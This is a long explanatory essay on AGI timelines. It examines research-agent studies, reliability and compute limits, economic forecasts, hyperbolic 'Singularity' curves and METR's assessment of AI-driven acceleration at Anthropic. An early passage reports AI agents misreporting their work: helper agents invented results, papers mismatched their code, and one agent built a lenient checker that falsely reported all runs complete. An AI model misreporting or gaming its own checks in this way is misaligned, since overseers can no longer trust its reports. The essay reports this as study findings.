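| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 84% | 4 of 15 |

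The finding that none of the 135 papers met every condition makes the agents look further from success than the table does. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of forty independent conditions would meet all forty only 13% of the time, so a strict pass rate can stay near zero while the work improves a lot. Some conditions covered record-keeping, and 128 papers lacked a required file or record. But 83 also missed the scientific targets, so record-keeping doesn't explain the result. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which is a reason to be cautious about its lead.

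The two studies had different results on whether Opus 4.8 reports its work honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting, while all 15 of the model's papers failed the check by Lee and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or invented results. Lee and colleagues' later check was also stricter, since a single mismatch between a paper and its code was enough to fail the paper.

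One failure shows why agents can miss their own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 planned to run some experiments at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for completeness, but based it on the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs finished, although four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues found lenient checking of this kind in 58 of the 64 runs they examined by hand.

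If the milestone is an AI that can replace a researcher, these studies are strong evidence that it hasn't arrived but weaker evidence that it is far off. The share of conditions met rose from 60% to 80% over three models in Anthropic's Opus line, though nobody knows whether the remaining conditions will take as long as the earlier ones or much longer.

### Abilities said to be missing

Some researchers expect AGI to take a long time because they think current systems lack an ability that more training of the same kind won't provide. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He argued that agents could not yet do an intern's job, partly because they don't learn continually. An intern can be expected to remember something after being told once, whereas a model starts each session with the same trained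 knowledge, plus any notes somebody gives it.

A fair test of this view would be to leave an agent in a job for six months and see whether it improves without retraining. If agents passed such tests across many occupations by 2028, Karpathy's estimate of a decade would have been too long. The existing evidence covers much shorter periods. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment at Epoch AI in which strong models kept notes on a complex board game but still hadn't improved after thirty attempts. Astra, by contrast, quickly learned the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness preserved its reasoning, but learning within a game is much easier than learning a profession.

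Karpathy has changed his mind about how useful agents are. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80% of it to agents. He didn't present this as a change to his AGI timeline.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that models trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a "world model", an internal picture of how the world behaves that they can use to plan. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. If a system built around a language model learned new physical skills that quickly, it would be strong evidence against his view. He still held that view in late 2025, when he left Meta to found a company that builds world models. But his objection concerns the route to AGI, and he has suggested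 that a different kind of system could get there within about a decade, so quoting him in support of a date in the 2060s misrepresents him.

Marcus has given an unusually clear account of what would prove him wrong. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks:

- explaining what is going on in a film;
- answering questions about a novel;
- cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
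- turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus would lose his bet if AI could do at least three of its tasks in 2029. The mathematical task now looks much more achievable than it did in 2022, while the cooking task still depends on robotics. But he could lose even if AI makes no progress in cooking.

The survey most often quoted in these arguments appears in a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Unlike the LEAP panel's median of 2050, this figure isn't tied to a date. Someone who expected a new method in 2027 and AGI in 2029 could have answered "very unlikely". The claim is also hard to test, because companies keep changing their methods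 as they scale them. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning were only months old when the report appeared, and respondents may have disagreed about whether they counted as current. The 76% is good evidence that many researchers think AGI needs new ideas, but it doesn't show how long they expect those ideas to take.

### How much delay does reliability add?

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use to an employer. LeCun has argued that errors compound over a long chain of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it completes them 90% of the time. This calculation understates the success rate of agents that can notice and correct some of their errors. It also implies that a tenfold cut in the error rate allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

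METR's measurements allow a rough estimate of the delay. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's chance of failing is about the same in each minute of a task, which makes success decay like a radioactive substance:

> P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. If h is 12 hours, Ord's formula predicts success above 99% only for tasks of up to ten minutes. METR's logistic curve gives much shorter horizons at high success rates. It puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at only 1 hour 10 minutes, while Ord's formula gives almost four hours. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives about 19 seconds, but that figure is very uncertain because it depends on a few failures at very easy tasks.

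Suppose an employer wants 99% success on tasks that take a person eight hours. Reaching that level takes 5.5 doublings from a starting point of ten minutes, or 10.6 from 19 seconds. If the curves keep their shape, METR's fast and slow doubling times of 89 and 196 days give dates between June 2027 and October 2031. The demand for reliability is therefore a good reason to add several years to a forecast based on 50% success. Adding decades would require an argument that the trend will break, or that most valuable work is far harder for AI than METR's software tasks.

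### Power, chips and the cost of running models

The trend could break if companies ran short of inputs. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and that electricity and chip supply were the tightest limits. New power lines and plants take years to build. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which only three large companies make, so a chip designer can't expand faster than its memory suppliers. Shortages of this kind usually raise prices and slow growth without stopping it.

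Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because of how much computation further gains will require. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation on each answer. Further gains from reinforcement learning therefore become very expensive once it is a large part of a company's budget, and letting models think longer costs money every time someone uses them.

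We can work out how much this would delay a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, a work-year. Suppose the horizon keeps doubling every 89 days until the end of 2026 and progress then slows:

| Doubling time from January 2027 | Work-year horizon reached |
|---|---|
| 89 days (no slowdown) | November 2027 |
| 196 days | December 2028 |
| 1 year | September 2030 |
| 3 years | early 2038 |

If progress slows to half or even a quarter of its speed, the projected date, which is not a date for AGI, moves back by one to three years. A ten-year delay requires progress to become about twelve times slower. That could happen if several limits took effect together or if investors lost patience, but the claim that "scaling will slow down" is not enough to establish a slowdown that large.

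The cost of running models already limits their use. About one in five respondents to a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said their organisation had restricted AI because of operating costs. The price per token (the short unit of text by which companies charge) has fallen, but usage has grown faster. The organisations that benefited most from AI were about three times as likely as others to report that cost limited their use of coding agents. They were also planning larger increases in spending, so they seem to have found the agents worth paying for.

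Working longer doesn't always improve an agent's results. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and found no meaningful link, for a given agent, between how long it worked on a paper and how many conditions the paper met.

### Slow spread through the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing better methods, building useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and working practices around them, which took about forty years. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, rules and caution slow adoption further.

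Software does spread faster than factory equipment. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Redesigning work around AI is slower, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Almost three quarters of the organisations with the largest gains from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest.

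People can expect substantial advances in AI without expecting much faster economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but forecast annual US growth of only 2.5%, compared with the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government and private forecasters.

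The researchers also described three possible levels of AI in 2030 and asked for forecasts under each. In the "rapid" scenario, which many would call AGI, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. Even then, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, compared with about 28 years at 2.5%.

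These forecasts may be too low. The economists cited historical base rates and adoption lags, but in every past case machines left people to do the remaining work. If AI could do nearly all of that work, including the research behind new technology, the human bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues measured would mostly disappear. Some growth models then predict an unprecedented acceleration in growth. The respondents were also much less certain about the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the economy came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive.

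Narayanan and Kapoor have limited their own argument. In a November 2025 essay with members of the AI Futures Project, they agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree with the project, largely about whether that will happen soon.

A commenter who writes that "growth is still 2%, so AGI is decades away" is making an inference that most people in the Chicago survey would reject. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 while expecting growth to stay close to normal. Slow adoption could still delay AGI by reducing funding. Training runs depend on investors who expect customers to pay, and if profits stay as rare as McKinsey's respondents report, companies may be unable to finance the next increase in computation.

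## Testing a Singularity date drawn from a growth curve

Some growth models produce curves that accelerate until they reach infinity on a particular date. Anyone can calculate that date from a few measurements, and writers have offered such dates as forecasts of a Singularity. The dates can look very precise, and one of them has just passed.

### Why a hyperbola has a date and an exponential doesn't

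A quantity that doubles every year is still finite after a thousand years. To reach infinity it needs infinitely many doublings, and these fit into a finite time only if they keep getting shorter. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, they take two years in total.

The general equation for this kind of growth is:

> dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by x shows that the growth rate is a·x^b, so b measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If b is 0, the rate is constant and the curve is an exponential. If b is 1, a quantity twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If b is negative, the rate falls as the quantity gets larger.

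Moving the x terms to one side and integrating from a starting value x_0 at time t_0 gives:

> x_0^(−b) − x^(−b) = a·b·(t − t_0)

When b is positive, x^(−b) shrinks to zero as x goes to infinity. The date of infinity is therefore:

> t_s = t_0 + 1/(a·b·x_0^b)

The growth rate at the start is a·x_0^b, so the time until the Singularity is 1/(b × that rate). With b = 1 and growth of 2% a year, that is 50 years. Any positive b, however small, gives a date, because each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last. That is half as long when b is 1 and 90% as long when b is 0.152.

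An exponential curve has no point that marks the Singularity, so to get his date of 2045, Kurzweil had to choose a level of computing power that would count as it.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a short article in *Science* about world population. In most species, crowding slows growth. They suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at overcoming hazards and grows faster. They fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day:

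> N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and the exponent corresponds to a b of about 1.01. The curve typically missed the estimates by only 7%. It reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way. The table compares the curve's mid-year values with rounded modern estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
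| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

For three decades the real population was above the curve. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993.

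That record was weaker support for the date than it seemed. Someone who started from 3 billion people in 1960 and assumed steady growth of 1.9% a year would also have correctly predicted 5.3 billion for 1990, but growth at that rate never reaches infinity. A hyperbola and an exponential are hard to tell apart until the hyperbola gets close to the date at which it becomes infinite.

The trend broke because the growth rate stopped rising. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half, but the formula required 15.5% by 2020. In most of the world, people became richer and had fewer children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak in the early 1960s. According to *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'*, an article on the Slovenian site 24ur, he told *Popular Science* that von Foerster's picture was correct just when it stopped being correct. The stated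 error of 5.5 years allowed for noise in the data but not for the chance that the curve was wrong.

Von Foerster probably didn't expect the date to come true. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, stresses that von Foerster's article was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected something to limit the population. The article proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, which is now slightly below half its 1960 level. Some coverage this November also got the mathematics wrong. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) describes the model as exponential, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, so it would not have given a doomsday date.

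### World output and the year 2047

A similar curve for the world economy reaches infinity two decades later. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks to the growth equation so it could produce alternative histories with different plagues and booms. When the model projects forward from 2019, the median year of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% interval of 16 years either way.

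Roodman also gives an economic reason for the curve. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36. After a third generation, output reaches 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation, which is exponential growth. Technology makes the difference because everyone can use the same idea at once, and because a richer world can pay for more research.

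He doesn't believe in infinite output, and lists several problems with the model:

- Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower.
- The 95% interval leaves out any doubt about whether the equation is the right one.
- New ideas take time to spread. In the example above, output gets very large but is still finite after any number of generations.
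- When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

Starting the same model in 10,000 BCE gives a median explosion year of 1527, so its predictions over long spans can be off by centuries. Roodman concludes that long-run growth is unstable and that another economic explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI.

The 2047 date is also less independent of von Foerster's than it appears. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of early output are largely estimates of population multiplied by a fixed income per person. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) also notes that population growth alone would have made world output grow hyperbolically. Much of Roodman's curve therefore reflects the population trend that ended in the 1960s.

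Readers can check this forecast well before 2047. Roodman's simpler version, without the shocks, puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, up from $74 trillion in 2019. That requires average growth of about 11% a year, while the world economy has been growing at around 3%. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median date of 2047, which Roodman contrasts with a conventional view in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

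### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen's web essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* applies hyperbolas to AI, half in jest, and comes with a countdown to the millisecond. It uses five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge for language models;
- how many tokens a dollar buys;
- the time between major model releases;
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, which appears without anyone having trained for it;
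- the share of code that AI writes for users of GitHub's Copilot.

Pedersen first looked for a single date that suited all five measures. The best fit was always the latest date the search allowed, because straight lines fitted most of the data well and a hyperbola that reaches infinity far in the future is almost a straight line. Pedersen then fitted each measure separately and kept only those that fitted one date better than earlier or later ones. Only the count of papers did, so the 2034 date comes from how fast researchers are writing about emergence. Pedersen concludes that human attention is accelerating while machines improve at a constant rate.

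The first half of that conclusion is fair, but the second doesn't follow. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth. MMLU scores and the share of code can't exceed 100%, so they couldn't have gone to infinity however fast AI improved. The Copilot series has only two points, and a hyperbola of this type can fit two points perfectly.

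Someone posted the essay to Hacker News on 10 February 2026. The aggregator AIToolly then ran an item about the discussion, *Hacker News Discusses 'The Singularity Will Occur on a Tuesday'* (2026), whose only source text was the word "Comments". A reader, Connor Shepherd, found that three of the essay's MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them the next day and reran the fit. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because the MMLU scores had never affected it.

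### Time horizons that reach infinity

Serious AI forecasts sometimes contain the same mathematics. Suppose a model's time horizon doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is:

> 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting level. The table shows how long two hypothetical models would take to reach a work-year horizon of 2,000 hours.

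| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

The weaker model's horizon starts 3,600 times shorter than the stronger model's. This puts it almost four years behind if every doubling takes the same amount of time, but only nine months behind if each doubling takes less time than the last.

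The timelines model published with *AI 2027* gave about 40% probability to a curve like this, called "superexponential". The curve started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so it reached infinity after 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that the choice of curve largely determined the answer, and pointed to a test by a Reddit user, mambo-12345, who cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035.

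titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The model's other main curve was labelled "exponential", but it accelerated too, because the authors had added a speedup from AI-assisted research. Run backwards, that speedup implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022 for the same effort. One of the authors had separately estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

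Lifland replied on LessWrong for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, and admitted that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model well. They also agreed that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary". But they still defended superexponential growth, arguing that the step from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than the step from one day to ten, because an AI that could do a century-long project would need few new skills for a longer one. They added that someone who rejected this argument but accepted the rest of the model should still give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

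titotal is right that the data didn't support a particular date of infinity, and 40% was a lot of probability to give a single curve with a fixed 10% reduction. Lifland's updated model allowed for uncertainty about that figure. However, a constant doubling time is also an assumption, and forecasters have to consider some mechanisms before there is data on them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* makes a similar complaint, that titotal demands too close a match with past data.

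Newer results haven't settled whether the doubling time is steady or shrinking. Counting from April 2025, the superexponential curve, without the extra speedup, gives 5.4 doublings by mid-November 2026. That averages one every 3.6 months, the same as the steady rate that news reports gave for METR's latest measurements. Both curves therefore reach the same horizon in November 2026, but two years later they would differ by a factor of more than a million. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed the disagreement over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. They now prefer coding uplift, partly because it is less sensitive to the choice of curve.

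### How to test a date of infinity

It is easy to see how much such a date depends on a single measurement. Solving the growth equation gives a curve that three points determine completely:

> x = x_0 · (1 − (t − t_0)/(t_s − t_0))^(−1/b)

The table below uses METR's 50% horizons, with GPT-4 as the first point and Claude Opus 4.6 as the last, and changes one value at a time.

| Middle point | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Infinite in |
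|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 hours | September 2027 |
| GPT-5 | 12 hours | January 2029 |
| o3 | 12 hours | December 2030 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 hours | March 2030 |

Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with o3, which came out two months later, delays the date of infinity by more than three years. The last row uses roughly the horizon that METR found for Opus 4.6 when it excluded its public tasks. That change moves an ordinary extrapolation by only a few months but moves the date of infinity by two and a half years. A fit to all the models would be steadier than these three-point curves, but even two thousand years of population data left a wide range of possible dates. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an interactive version of von Foerster's formula, in which a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent.

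Nothing physical becomes infinite, so growth must eventually slow below what the curve predicts, and it helps to estimate when. Population growth would have matched von Foerster's formula in 2020 only if about two in three women of childbearing age had given birth that year. The curve therefore had to fail before 2026, even if nobody had chosen to have a smaller family.

For AI, one limit is the time it takes to train a new model. Suppose companies can't produce a better model more than once a month. On the *AI 2027* curve, the doubling time falls to a month after 35 months, when the 80% horizon is about 5,000 hours, or two and a half work-years. One of the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks and the other thought ten years, so this limit would come too late to affect the first forecast but could delay the second. A curve that can't reach infinity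 may therefore still reach the milestone soon. Lifland and colleagues have since added training time to their model, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff.

The most important test is whether some mechanism makes growth faster as the quantity gets larger, and whether it will keep working. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the end of this acceleration to falling birth rates. Once extra output no longer led to extra people, income per person in the richest economies grew at a roughly constant rate. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that new ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs ever more researchers.

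Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960*, an essay about how slower population growth "cancelled" the Singularity, that AI might restore the missing link by turning money directly into researchers. That would give a reason to expect hyperbolic growth, which Pedersen's count of papers doesn't. But like Good's intelligence explosion, it depends on further gains not getting harder to find too quickly.

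## Judging whether AI is speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research by a growing amount. Until late 2026, most public evidence about this came from the AI companies themselves. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Within days, the assessment became the main evidence for very short timelines.

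### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

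The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's chart, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon's doubling time has fallen from about four months to about two.

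Overall, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speedup, "perhaps" 80%, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and makes few important contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

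Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the redacted evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

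The 80% figure is expert testimony, and deserves less weight than an estimate with published working. Readers can't see the redacted evidence, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions don't suggest that METR is wrong, however, and its staff were free to reach conclusions that Anthropic disliked.

### How firm is the factor of 1.9?

The 95% interval covers noise in the scores but not every choice about how to analyse them. When METR varied those choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

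| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| dprkay's fit, apart from a one-off jump | 1.63 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included every developer. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the starting rate too low and 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make a comparison with them misleading. Naam's explanation is closer to the first, as he thinks much of Anthropic's speedup came from catching up with the leading companies, which is easier than moving the frontier. METR also says Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

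The 1.9 also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Infobae explains that METR's number is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. The newsletter thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos rather than a lasting change in the rate.

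A one-off jump and a steeper slope can look almost the same in the first year but lead to different progress afterwards. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year. If a new and larger kind of model adds a one-off 14 points, the company gains 29 points that year and 15 the next. If the slope has doubled, it gains 30 points in both years. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well, but agrees that METR's evidence counts against a jump alone.

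The estimates could also be too low. METR notes signs that a few growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact. Together, the estimates make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but they don't establish that it is as large as twofold. A forecast that depends on an acceleration of exactly twofold is therefore one scenario among several.

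### How much faster must the researchers be?

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model in 2020, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the researchers themselves far more than twice as fast.

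Cotra first divides progress into growth in training computation and improvements in methods, which get more out of the same computation. The two multiply, so their growth rates add. If each used to supply one unit of growth a year, the total was two. For the total to reach four while computation still supplies one, better methods must supply three, which is three times as much as before. If methods had supplied two thirds of the old growth, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that training computation kept growing at its old rate, which is the best-supported part of METR's account.

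The next step divides the work of finding better methods between researchers' labor and the computation they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

> rate of improvement in methods = √(labor × experiment computation)

If AI affects only the labor, doubling this rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

Taking the square root assumes that extra labor can make up fairly well for a shortage of computation. Demirer and colleagues found that human review limits software output. If computation for experiments limited AI research as tightly, and had not grown, even unlimited labor would raise the rate of improvement by only about 26%. For AI to have doubled overall progress, either the limit must be looser or computation for experiments must also have grown.

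Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work, and the speedup from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that after several months of faster progress, this would require an uplift of perhaps 10, but she calls that figure very uncertain and doesn't derive it from a measured rate at which ideas get harder to find.

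The answer depends heavily on the initial overall speedup. The table below repeats her first two steps for other values, assuming that computation and methods used to contribute equally.

| Overall speedup due to AI | Speedup in finding better methods | Uplift to researchers' labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Cotra points out that 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated their own uplift at about 12 on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But her method gives anything from 2.6 to 25 across the range of speedups that would not surprise METR, even before the adjustment for harder ideas, so a match with 12 does little to test it.

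The polls are also weak evidence by themselves. METR points out that employees put little effort into their answers, and that one person's uplift is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) similarly found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating their own uplift. An uplift of 12 means doing a year's work in a month. Across a whole job, that requires AI to have removed at least eleven twelfths of the time the job used to take, including meetings, reading and waiting for experiments. That is more plausible for coding than for research as a whole.

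### Faster researchers or more experiments?

Cotra's second step assumes that computation for experiments kept growing at its old rate, but METR's public findings don't establish that. METR rules out faster growth only in the computation for training models, which is a separate budget. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the experiment budget must have grown too. If AI lets researchers come up with and code many more experiments, the company has a strong reason to give them more processors to run them. Some staff METR interviewed described something like this. One said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another said that code no longer holds the work back, only ideas and computation do.

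Tadepalli uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

> software progress = labor^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies labor by K and the company also multiplies experiment computation by K. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and on a logarithmic scale labor accounts for 55% of the increase. If the 80% that METR attributes to AI is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44% and experiment computation for 36%, with 20% left for other causes.

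The same reasoning lowers Cotra's result. If both inputs rose together, tripling the rate of improvement would take a labor uplift of 3 instead of 9, which would no longer agree with the staff's 12.

Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of computation costs the same as the last, but acknowledges this is probably false, because Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, the company would have added much less computation, and AI's share would be back at 80%. Knowing how much computation Anthropic uses for experiments would largely settle this, but that figure isn't public. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't determine AI's share.

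Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more processors only because AI had made its researchers so productive, then in one sense AI caused the whole gain. But for a forecast, it is better to separate the gain from AI's help to researchers from the gain from more processors. A company can give every researcher a better model on the same day, but it has to wait for processors and power, so growth that depends on them is more likely to slow.

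### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its members now expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace even the best human researchers, in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

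They start from METR's estimate that the pace has doubled, with 80% of the doubling due to AI, and put the speedup from AI alone at 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It also greatly surprised them, because in August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

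The forecasters then used several methods to turn the speedup into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
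| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| The project's full model, filtered | February 2027 |

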